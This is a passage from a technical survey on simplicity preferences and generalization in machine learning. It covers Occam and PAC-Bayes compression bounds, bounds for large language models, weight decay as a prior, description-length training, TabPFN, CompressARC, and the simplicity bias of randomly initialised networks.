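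They suggest scoring a model only after it has trained on part of the data, because the early predictions mostly test the prior. In their experiment, this picked the line under every prior they tried. It also changes the result for the coin. Averaged over all orders of the 100 tosses, the unknown coin takes 10.6 bits for the first ten and 89.6 for the remaining 90. The fair coin takes 90 bits for those 90 tosses, so the unknown coin now wins by 0.4 bits.

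Lotfi and colleagues recommend a similar score for machine learning. Evidence measures how likely the prior was to produce the training data, but someone choosing a trained model wants to know how well it will predict after training. They show that evidence can be negatively correlated with performance on new data across neural-network architectures. Evidence can also overfit if someone tunes the prior to the data, much as a code designed after seeing the data can give any data a short description.

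BIC assumes a regular model, in which the range of well-fitting parameters shrinks as 1/√n in every direction. A coin-toss model can violate this assumption. If all 100 tosses are heads, the best fit is θ = 1, at the edge of the permitted range, and the likelihood falls away much faster than usual. BIC then estimates the negative log evidence as 3.3 bits, but the exact value with a uniform prior is log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits.

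Parameter count is a poor measure of complexity for neural networks. Suppose a network with a million weights sorts 50,000 images into ten classes. Listing the labels directly takes at most about 166,000 bits, but the AIC penalty alone is 1.4 million bits and the BIC penalty is 7.8 million. Both criteria would therefore rank random guessing above the network, however well it predicts. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, so the count overstates the network's flexibility. A correction to BIC replaces the count with a quantity measured on the trained network. A count can also understate flexibility, as it does for the family sin(ax), whose single parameter can store a whole table of signs.

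Bayesian evidence is sound in principle for neural networks but very hard to compute. Random draws from the prior almost never fit the data, and the common Laplace approximation covers only the region around one solution, though a network has many.

Prequential coding is more practical, since it needs only repeated training on growing portions of the data. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract the code length of the labels under the final network from the prequential code length. They call the difference the regret and treat it as a measure of the network's complexity. For the coin under Laplace's rule, the regret is 100.1 − 97.1 = 3.0 bits. In their experiments on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalization gap. This result is encouraging, but it covers only two similar datasets.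 The prequential code length also leaves out the bits needed to describe the architecture and training procedure. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) note that a full description of the data must include the learner, since a learner built around one dataset could otherwise give that dataset a very short code.

### Comparison with held-out data

The usual alternative is to fit each model on part of the data and compare their losses on the rest. This works for any method and any measure of loss, and it needs no prior or parameter count. However, the comparison is noisy when samples are small. If θ is 0.6, a fair-coin model will have a lower loss on 50 held-out tosses than a model with the exact value about 23 per cent of the time.

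Cross-validation reduces the noise by using different parts of the data in turn as the test set. The leave-one-out version predicts each toss from the other 99, so each head has probability 59/99 and each tail 39/99. The total is 98.6 bits, almost the same as AIC. Ding and colleagues report that leave-one-out and AIC agree in large samples under regularity conditions, and that cross-validation behaves like BIC if the test portion is far larger than the training portion. Fong and Holmes proved that averaging the cross-validation score over all test sets of a given size, then adding these averages for every size from 1 to n, gives exactly the logarithm of the evidence. Evidence therefore includes predictions made with little or no training data, which ordinary validation leaves out.

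Validation on held-out data can replace a complexity penalty when data is plentiful and the goal is to predict more data from the same source. It is less suited to finding the smallest correct model, because leave-one-out cross-validation, like AIC, sometimes chooses a model that is too large. Comparing very many models on the same held-out data also overfits to that data.

Validation cannot distinguish between rules that agree on every held-out case. For example, f(x) = x and the cubic agree when the only inputs are 4, 8 and 11. A two-part code can give them different scores, but the difference comes entirely from the code someone chose for the rules.

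## What a simplicity guarantee covers

Held-out data can give a bound on a trained rule's error on new data from the same source. With a prior, the training data alone can give a similar bound, with a margin that grows with the rule's description length. The proof of this second bound is short and shows what the bound depends on.

### The Occam bound

Take a rule h that someone fixed before seeing any data. Its true error R(h) is the probability that it gets a new case wrong, and its training error R̂(h) is the share of the m training examples it gets wrong. If the examples and the new case are independent draws from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is too low by ε or more:

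Prob[R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + ε] ≤ e^(−2mε²).

With 10,000 examples, the chance of an error of two percentage points or more is at most e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000.

A learner chooses its rule after seeing the data, though, and among thousands of candidates some will look good by luck. The union bound deals with this. It says that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. Allow each rule a chance δP(h) of exceeding its margin, where P is the prior and δ is the total risk one accepts. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the margin for that rule. The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the allowances add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule therefore satisfies

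R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m ).

This is the Occam bound. It holds for whichever rule the learner picks, by whatever method. A rule with a code of L bits has ln(1/P(h)) = 0.693L, which gives these margins for δ = 0.05:

| Description length | Margin with 10,000 examples | Margin with 1,000,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 bits (a single rule, fixed in advance) | 0.012 | 0.001 |
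| 100 bits | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 5.9 | 0.59 |

A margin above 1 is vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 1. The margin passes 1 once the code is longer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

The proof requires only that the prior be fixed before the data come in and add up to at most 1. The short codes need not go to rules that look simple. In the nineteen-number example, a prior spread evenly over the 361 straight lines gives each line a margin of 0.021 with 10,000 examples. A prior spread evenly over the rival family of 361 cubics, or over 361 functions picked at random, gives each function the same margin. The choice of family affects the training error instead. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the cubic family fits most samples badly if the truth is f(x) = x, and the lines do if the truth is the cubic.

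The prior need not be one the learner used. Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that anyone can evaluate the bound with any prior, and that a poorly matched prior only makes the bound loose.

The proof requires new cases to come from the training distribution, because Hoeffding's inequality relates a sample to the distribution it was drawn from. When only the inputs 4, 8 and 11 occur in training, the bound certifies both f(x) = x and the cubic rule at an error of about 2 per cent. Both certificates are correct for that distribution but don't cover the other sixteen inputs.

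PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from single rules to a distribution Q over rules. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 1,024 settings of a model, and 64 of them fit equally well. Specifying one setting takes 10 bits, but drawing one at random from the 64 takes only 4, because the result of the draw doesn't need to be specified. When Q puts all its weight on one rule, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) again.

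### Networks that fit anything

Older learning theory measures the capacity of a whole class of rules, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small enough for the amount of data, every rule in the class has a training error close to its true error, whatever distribution the data come from.

Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little this guarantees for neural networks. They replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, while the same networks trained on the true labels did well on new images. With ten possible labels assigned at random, every rule errs on 90 per cent of new cases, so the generalization gap was about 90 points. A guarantee that depends only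 on the class of rules and the sample size is the same for true labels as for random ones, so it has to allow for a gap that large even when the labels are true.

The part of the class that training can reach cannot be small either, because training reached rules that fit noise. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common methods for reducing overfitting: weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (disabling random units during training) and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). Accuracy on new images fell only slightly.

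Double descent also conflicts with classical statistics, which predicts that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises as it starts to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles, but only up to the size at which the model can just fit all the training data. Beyond that size, the error fell again and could drop below its earlier minimum.

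The linear regression example from earlier helps explain the second fall. If the weights must add up to 2, a model with one weight has to set it to 2, which gives a square of 4. With two weights, the smallest sum of squares is 2, and with three it is 4/3. A larger model therefore lets gradient descent reach perfect fits with smaller norms, though a smaller norm doesn't necessarily mean better predictions.

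Wilson reproduces double descent in a linear model and traces reports of it back to at least 1989. Curth and colleagues (2023), whom Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, argue that for several simpler methods, error follows the classical curve, with no second descent, when plotted against the effective number of parameters instead of the raw number. They did not examine deep networks.

### A flexible model with a soft preference

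Wilson's answer is that none of this calls for a new theory of generalization. A learner can have an enormous class of rules and still generalize if it ranks them, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His running example is a polynomial of very high degree, trained to minimise the misfit to the data plus the penalty

Σ γ^j w_j², with γ > 1,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. If γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x and 1,024 on x^10. The model uses high powers only where low ones fail, yet it can still fit pure noise exactly if the misfit counts for enough.

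Wilson compared a quadratic, a degree-15 polynomial and a penalised degree-15 polynomial on three regression problems of different complexity. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two at every sample size. He also reproduced the noisy-label experiment on CIFAR-10 images with a Gaussian process, a classical method that places a prior directly on functions and favours smooth ones. It fitted every altered label and still generalised reasonably, with accuracy falling steadily as the share of altered labels rose.

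The penalty in the polynomial is explicit, whereas in a neural network the preference has to come from somewhere else. Wilson relies here on Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that networks and real data share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and that larger networks have more of it. Compression offers a way to check the claim for a particular network. The length of any file that reconstructs the network is an upper bound on its complexity, and for a file of C bits

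ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

The extra term accounts for marking where the file ends. Anything fixed before seeing the data, including the architecture, does not count toward the file size. One trains the network, measures its training error, compresses it and puts the file size into the Occam bound. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), contains the best-known result of this kind. For a network with millions of parameters, it gives an upper bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error, with 95 per cent confidence.

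Zhang and colleagues proposed that any measure of generalization must give different results on natural and random labels. Code length passes this test because ten-way random labels take 3.3 bits each to store. That exceeds the limit of 2.9 bits per example, so the bound is vacuous for random labels, where generalization is impossible.

The bound is much less informative about networks that interpolate partly noisy data. Suppose there are two classes and a random tenth of all labels are flipped. A network that fits every training label has to store which ones were flipped, at about 0.47 bits per example, so the length of its code grows in proportion to the number of examples. The margin then stays above 0.40 however many examples there are. A sharper bound for rules with no training errors lowers this to 0.28. The best possible rule would err on 10 per cent of new cases. An interpolating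 network might come close to that, but a compression bound can't confirm it.

### Bounds for language models

For language models, the difficulty was having too few independent examples. The theorem needs independent draws, which in a text collection are most naturally whole documents, but modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds, for models of up to about 800 million parameters. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds required compressing the models so severely that they produced ungrammatical text. The 2024 paper treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a data point and gave bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

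*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bounds. In a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits to store each parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gap between true and training loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). Training loss is around 2 nats, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The true loss is therefore guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats, which corresponds to choosing among 45 tokens. Random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats.

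The bound covers only how the loss would change if one kept each passage of the training text fixed and redrew the token that follows it. Good prediction of these redrawn tokens makes good prediction on whole new documents plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest bounds for pretraining. It shortens the code by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights. The model to be coded, called the student, generates candidate batches of text from its current distribution, using a random-number generator with a public seed. A teacher model trained on real data selects one of the batches, and the student trains on it. The code records only the index of each selected batch. Each index takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is small when the two models' distributions are close. Anyone with the code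 can repeat the student's training without access to the teacher.

The resulting code takes close to 1 bit per parameter for models trained with 20 tokens per parameter. The largest term in the bound of Finzi and colleagues is the code length per training token multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 cuts that term from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. Qiu and colleagues also found that bits per parameter fall as models grow, which tightens the bound, and that larger models need fewer total bits to reach a given loss. This supports Wilson's claim that size can strengthen a simplicity preference. The guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher, which was trained on real text in the usual way. Producing the code would take impractically long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length instead.

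Fine-tuning allows much shorter codes, because the base model already exists and the code only has to describe the change to it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied models trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They trained a large update, then trained a student with very few adjustable numbers to reproduce its behaviour. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of standard fine-tuning, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the fine-tuned models' actual scores.

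Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with about 300,000 labelled answers, the upper bounds on error for their most compact judges were 16.9 to 22.6 per cent. The standard fine-tuning method, LoRA, produced updates of 0.8 to 28 million bits on the same data, and its error bound was 100 per cent. But the certified judges' error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges.

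The shortest possible update for one 8-billion-parameter judge has 32 numbers of 2 bits each and a shared 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in all. On BeaverTails, those 80 bits add about one percentage point to the Occam bound, so nearly all of the certified error is training error. On the smallest benchmark, which has 792 examples, they add 19 points.

An 80-bit description is short only relative to the base model, which is part of the description language. The theorem allows this only if the base model is independent of the examples used for the certificate. If those examples were in its pretraining data, the prior was not fixed in advance, and the bound does not apply. Anyone relying on such a certificate should check for that overlap.

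Neither certificate holds when conditions change. Lamb and colleagues say that a new system prompt, a different mix of user prompts or an update to the monitored model counts as distribution shift and requires a new calculation. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for a new distribution, but it needs labelled examples from that distribution. Because the model was chosen without those examples, the bound has no description-length term and is an ordinary held-out test that doesn't depend on the model's simplicity.

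### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that appealing to soft preferences leaves an explanatory gap. Capacity is a property of a class of rules, and a theorem links low capacity to a small generalization gap for every distribution. Explanations of interpolating networks instead rely on a property of the one rule that training found, such as small norm, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking such a property to good prediction, and the property also depends on the choice of language.

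The Occam bound gives each rule its own margin, so it looks like a counterexample. One reply is that compression bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. The proof partly supports this. A short code helps only because few rules can have one. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over all rules of at most k bits, the Occam bound is a statement about a class with at most 2^k members, and a rule gets its margin from being put in that class before anyone saw the data.

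However, the objection seems too strong as a case against compression bounds. Like the classical limit, their limit on the generalization gap requires no assumption that the world is simple. We can measure whether a given network both fits its data and compresses well, and if it does, the certificate holds regardless of why.

The bound doesn't explain why training on real data keeps producing such networks. Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument doesn't either, since the training curve is evidence that a model's complexity is low but not of why it is low. Ebtekar and colleagues trace the same gap to the choice of preference. A flexible class protects against underfitting, but a soft preference guarantees against overfitting only if it suits the problem. Explanations based on small norm or smoothness are even weaker until someone supplies a code in which such rules are short and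 works out the margin.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to close the gap but endorse none. One is to hold that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (2025) proposes, as a basic principle of inductive reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nothing more fundamental can justify the principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that such a general claim explains much about machine learning. If the success of neural networks is used as evidence that the world is simple, the world's simplicity can't also explain that success.

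Alternatively, the data may be simple because people made them so. Scientists and engineers decide what to record, sort it into categories and standardise the format, and these choices may introduce simple patterns. Nobody has to add a particular pattern by hand, since an image network receives only grids of colour values. This explanation works less well for internet text, which people assembling a dataset do little more than collect.

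The remaining option is to give up on a general principle and defend a specific preference in one domain. Batterman and Woodward (2025) do this for photographs, arguing that real images have characteristic statistics, including correlations among many pixels at once and regularities that repeat across scales, and that deep networks are well suited to exploiting them. It is unclear whether they would call this a preference for simplicity.

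Evidence that one preference doesn't suit every domain supports this local approach. Teney and colleagues (2025) found that the preference built into standard networks is close to optimal for classifying images but inadequate for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. But Goldblum and colleagues, whom Wilson cites, found that even networks designed for images have a provable bias suited to tabular data. The two findings are compatible because a non-vacuous bound only has to beat guessing, so a better-matched preference could still do much better. Researchers can also test a local assumption on the data at hand, for instance by measuring whether a new set of images has the statistics that Batterman and Woodward describe.

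## Building an explicit simplicity preference into a learner

Engineers have four main ways to make a learner favour simple rules. They can penalise large weights, minimise a description length during training, train a network on artificial problems that mostly have simple rules, or compress each new problem separately. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in how closely the trained system matches the preference its designers wrote down.

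### Weight decay as a prior

Weight decay adds very little computation to training. At every step, the optimiser multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 and then makes its usual update. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian prior on the weights.

Suppose the prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The most probable weights given the data are those that minimise

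L(w) + (λ/2) Σ w_i², with λ = 1/σ²,

where L(w) is −ln P(data | w), the training loss summed over all examples. If g_i is the slope of L with respect to weight i, a gradient step of size η on this objective is

w_i ← w_i − η(g_i + λw_i) = (1 − ηλ)w_i − ηg_i.

The factor (1 − ηλ) is the weight decay. With σ = 0.5, the penalty for a weight of 1 is 2 nats (2.9 bits) larger than for a weight of 0.

Engineers usually average the loss over the n examples, which makes the prior's variance σ² = 1/(nλ). A coefficient of 0.0001 then corresponds to a σ of 0.45 with 50,000 examples but 0.045 with 5 million, so reusing the same coefficient on a larger dataset narrows the prior.

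Optimisers such as Adam divide each slope by s_i, a running estimate of its usual size. Decoupled weight decay leaves the shrinkage out of this division:

w_i ← (1 − ηλ)w_i − ηg_i/s_i.

If s_i has levelled off, training settles where g_i = −λs_i w_i. A penalty of (λs_i/2)w_i² would give the same result, so each weight has its own penalty. If s is 1 for one weight and 0.01 for another, the penalty on the second is a hundred times weaker. A prior must be fixed before the data arrive, but the s_i depend on the data and on how training goes. Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that most large networks now use decoupled decay, which breaks the Bayesian reading. Adding the penalty to the loss instead would preserve that reading, because s_i would then divide the penalty's gradient as well as g_i.

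### When a small norm means a short program

A small norm need not mean simplicity in any other sense, but Musat proves that it does for one kind of network. The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers over and over while its working memory grows, so it can run any program. Its weights are whole multiples of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the theorem says that

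min Σ|w_i|^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where the minimum is over all such networks that compute f, and p = 2 gives the usual sum of squares. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof turns networks into programs and programs into networks. Every non-zero weight has size at least δ, so the left-hand side is at least N, the number of non-zero weights. Musat first removes every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, leaving at most about N neurons. Specifying which neuron each weight connects to then takes about log2 N bits per weight, and everything else takes a number of bits proportional to N. A program of about N log2 N bits can therefore reproduce the network, so N cannot be much smaller than K/log2 K.

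In the other direction, Musat stores an n-bit program in the positions of the non-zero entries of a large sparse matrix. When n is very large, each position encodes close to log2 n bits, so about n/log2 n entries are enough. A small circuit reads the matrix, and a fixed set of additional weights runs the program.

This result supplies a code in which small-norm networks have short descriptions, so one can use the norm in an Occam bound. But the theorem describes the limit of very long programs, and convergence is slow. For a program of a million bits, K/log2 K is about 50,000, while the formula in Musat's proof requires about 375,000 matrix entries. The two figures come within a factor of two only for programs longer than about 10 trillion bits. A better construction might converge faster. The theorem also depends on the choice of universal machine, and this dependence disappears only in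 the same limit.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the smallest-norm network that exists, which gradient descent may not find. The penalty also has to be the right strength. For the global optimum to compress the data as well as the best program does, the penalty for each smallest-size weight must be about log2 C bits, where C is the length of the best two-part code for the data. That is 20 bits if C is a million and 30 if C is a billion, so a rough guess at C gives nearly the right penalty.

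Fixed precision is essential because a single weight of unlimited precision could store a whole lookup table, as the parameter a does in sin(ax). Musat also found that drawing weights independently at random does not reproduce a prior over programs. As the networks grow, either small-norm networks become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever produces any output.

### Minimising a description length directly

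An engineer can also train a network to minimise a two-part code length, but the result depends on the code for the weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for codes that do as well as program length. They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if, as the transformer gets more layers and a longer context, its best total length comes within a constant of

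min over f of [K(f) + log2(1/P(labels | inputs, f))].

The constant must be the same for every dataset.

The proof that such codes exist uses ALTA, a compiler that translates symbolic programs into transformer weights, to build a universal machine into a transformer. A row of adjustable tokens in front of the input holds a program, and the other weights act as its interpreter. The number of layers limits the program's running time, and the context length limits its memory. Under the prior, weights that encode an ℓ-bit program have a description length of ℓ bits.

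That prior gives every other setting of the weights a probability of zero, so gradient descent can't use it. Shaw and colleagues therefore built a smoother objective in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The objective penalizes the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these distributions and a prior. A weight that makes no difference to the output can keep its prior distribution and incur no penalty. The prior is a mixture of several Gaussians, shared by a group of weights and adjusted during training, so the penalty is small when weights cluster around a few values. This objective is also asymptotically optimal when every layer has the same weights.

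They tested it on parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. All three models classified the training strings perfectly, but their accuracy differed on strings of lengths not seen in training, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Accuracy outside the training lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Fit to the data only | not measured | 56.4% |
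| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Built by hand with ALTA | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The objective ranks the hand-built solution above the one that training found, which needs more than 3,000 times as many model bits. The optimiser therefore failed to minimise the objective. Had Shaw and colleagues trained only from random weights, they might have concluded that description length does little for generalisation.

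They traced part of the problem in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. The hand-built solution used a prior with several narrow peaks, but when the network was trained from random weights, the prior collapsed into a single peak. Each weight then took many more bits to encode. They suggest looking for optimisation methods that make this collapse less likely, or for different codes. The parity result comes from one simple task whose solution they already knew, so it doesn't show whether the objective's true minimum would generalise on harder tasks.

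### Teaching a prior through artificial data

Some priors are easy to sample from but hard to write as a penalty. TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, learns its preference from samples from such a prior. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that generates artificial tables, hid some of the labels and trained the network to predict them from the rest of the table. Given a real table with some labels missing, the trained network predicts them in a single pass, without changing its weights.

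This training approximates Bayesian prediction because average log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the correct conditional probabilities. Suppose each artificial table records tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was drawn from a uniform prior. Laplace's rule then gives the predictions with the lowest average loss, so training moves the learner toward that rule without anyone programming it in. TabPFN approximates Bayesian prediction in the same way, but with a much richer prior for which nobody could calculate the exact answer.

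Each artificial table comes, with equal probability, from a randomly drawn neural network or from a structural causal model, which is a graph where every variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise. The generator draws the graph and its functions at random, feeds noise through them, and picks some variables as columns and one as the label. Hollmann and colleagues define simplicity as having few nodes and parameters. They draw the typical number of nodes uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so a number between 10 and 20 is as likely as one between 100 and 200. The trained network tends to fit fairly smooth rules but fits more complex ones when it has more rows to learn from.

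Changing the preference requires changing the generator. The network tends to do worse on kinds of tables that the generator rarely produces. For example, the 2022 generator produced few tables with many irrelevant columns, and the network did worse when Hollmann and colleagues added irrelevant columns to real tables.

The 2022 model handled up to 1,000 rows. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 10,000. The new version was trained on around 100 million artificial tables for two weeks, using eight graphics processors. On classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest rival methods that had been tuned for four hours.

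The current version, described in *TabPFN-3* (2026), handles up to a million rows with 200 columns. On TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, it beat tuned ensembles of decision trees in at least 80 per cent of comparisons. It won 56 per cent of comparisons against AutoGluon, a system that combines many models and was tuned for four hours. These figures come from the developer, Prior Labs. TabPFN-3's advantage may not carry over to medicine, where *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports that older methods do as well as models of this kind.

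The stated preference has also changed. Prior Labs now aims for the widest possible range of datasets that still resemble real ones. It has added new kinds of graph, rapid oscillations, spatial patterns and changes over time, as well as tasks whose test rows follow a different distribution from the training rows. The 2022 paper's preference for small graphs therefore may not apply to TabPFN-3.

### Compressing each puzzle separately

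*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) introduces CompressARC, which applies a simplicity preference to one problem at a time, with no earlier training. Liao and Gu designed it for ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must produce the output for a new input.

For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with a randomly initialised network of 76,000 weights. The network turns a block of random numbers, z, into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. Training adjusts the weights and the distribution of z to minimise

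KL(distribution of z ‖ standard Gaussian) + log2(1/P(known grids | z)),

with both terms in bits. The first term is the information that z carries about the puzzle, and the second is the cost of correcting errors in the known grids. The missing grid doesn't appear in the objective, so the network fills it in with whatever its compressed description of the other grids implies.

Much of the preference is in the architecture. By default, the network gives no special role to any colour, ordering of the examples, rotation or reflection. If a puzzle treats one colour differently, z has to carry that information, which takes extra bits. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After training, 14 of the 18 parts of z carried no information. The other four recorded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with which direction.

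CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the easier training puzzles, with two guesses and about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. A standard image network trained under the same restrictions solved 0.75 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also reports the 20 per cent score and says the work won third place among the prize's papers.

Other methods score far higher than CompressARC. A brute-force search over hand-written rules had reached 40 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 per cent in late 2024, both on different sets of ARC puzzles. The leading models have improved greatly since. CompressARC's result is interesting because the system learned from only a handful of grids.

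Its designers did use the training puzzles as a guide when choosing its operations. It can crop, fill in gaps and connect dots, but it can't count, rotate shapes or repeat an operation many times. Liao and Gu attribute its abilities to particular layers they designed for the purpose. In effect, they chose a description language in which many ARC rules are short.

### Choosing a method and checking the result

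For a large network trained on a large dataset, weight decay is usually the only one of the four methods that requires little enough extra computation to be practical. Its coefficient is best tuned on held-out data, because under decoupled decay it doesn't express a fixed prior. Training on artificial data suits anyone who has many small problems of one kind and can write a generator for them. The initial training takes a lot of computation, but each problem takes little afterwards, and other people can inspect the generator. Test-time compression is worth trying when there are only a few examples, their symmetries are known, and minutes of computation per problem are acceptable. Description-length objectives express the preference most clearly, but they are mainly a research tool until optimisers can minimise them.

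With any of these methods, the trained system's preference may differ from the stated one. One check is to write a simple solution by hand and score it with the training objective. If the hand-written solution scores much better than the trained system, as in the parity experiment, the optimiser has strongly influenced which rule the system follows. This check only works for tasks simple enough for someone to write the solution.

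It also helps to look for anything the objective leaves out. CompressARC's objective doesn't count the bits in its 76,000 weights, so the system looks for a z that carries little information, however many bits the weights take. Liao and Gu call this omission "somewhat reckless". Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, while listing eight ten-by-ten grids in ten colours takes about 2,700, so the system can't be finding the shortest complete description of a puzzle. Liao and Gu also count errors in the known grids more heavily, which moves the objective further from a true code length.

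Small artificial datasets can also reveal a mismatch. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) gave the first version of TabPFN one green point at +1 and one red point at −1. Repeating the red point made red more likely on its own side, as expected, but it also made green more likely on the other side. McCarter could not tell whether this was the right answer under the prior or a flaw in the network. To settle this, one needs a prior simple enough that the exact answer can be calculated, as with the coins.

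McCarter also found no sign that this version could detect repeating patterns. The second version learned parity from 127 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten inputs and classified the rest with over 99 per cent accuracy. Parity changes whenever any single input changes, so "prefers smooth rules" is a poor description of that version.

It also helps to vary parts of the system that the stated preference doesn't mention, such as the random seed, the optimiser or the preparation of the data. In *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows*, a note on TabPFN-3's download page, Prior Labs offers versions of the model for data unlike the training data. These have the same weights as the standard release and differ only in preprocessing. Since preprocessing can change how the model extrapolates, an auditor has to test the whole pipeline. McCarter adds that such findings apply to one particular file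 of weights, so auditors need to repeat the tests whenever the developer releases a new one.

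## Measuring the preference of an untrained network

An ordinary neural network has no written preference to check it against, but researchers can estimate which functions it favours before training. They draw its weights at random, record the function it computes, and repeat this many times. How often each function appears is an estimate of its prior probability, which depends on both the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

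### Counting functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* for a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so listing a function's outputs in a fixed order gives a string of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3 × 10^38.

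In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used the same seven inputs with a network of 10 layers, each 40 units wide. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution 10^8 times, ran all 128 combinations of the inputs through each network and recorded the outputs as a string. They plotted each string's frequency against its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity.

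Lempel-Ziv complexity is based on how many pieces, called phrases, it takes to build a string by copying earlier parts of it. As you read from left to right, each phrase ends at the first point where it no longer matches anything earlier in the string. The string 0101010101010101 has three phrases: 0, then 1, then everything else, which repeats what came before. The string 0001101001000101 has the same length but six phrases: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. Multiplying the number of phrases by the logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 bits for these functions, gives a rough code length.

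The frequencies fall off exponentially with complexity, following the bound

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the measured complexity and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Because this is an upper bound, every complex function is rare, but a simple function can be rare too. In an earlier version of the work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, report that other measures, such as the number of logical operations in a formula, correlate well with Lempel-Ziv complexity on these functions. They knew of no such comparison for image datasets.

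Even 10^8 draws reveal only the most probable functions. At most 10^8 functions can have a probability of 1 in 10^8 or more, so nearly all of the 2^128 possible functions will never appear. Larger networks also have too many possible inputs to list, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues recorded how image networks with random weights labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They found signs of the same preference.

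### Order and chaos

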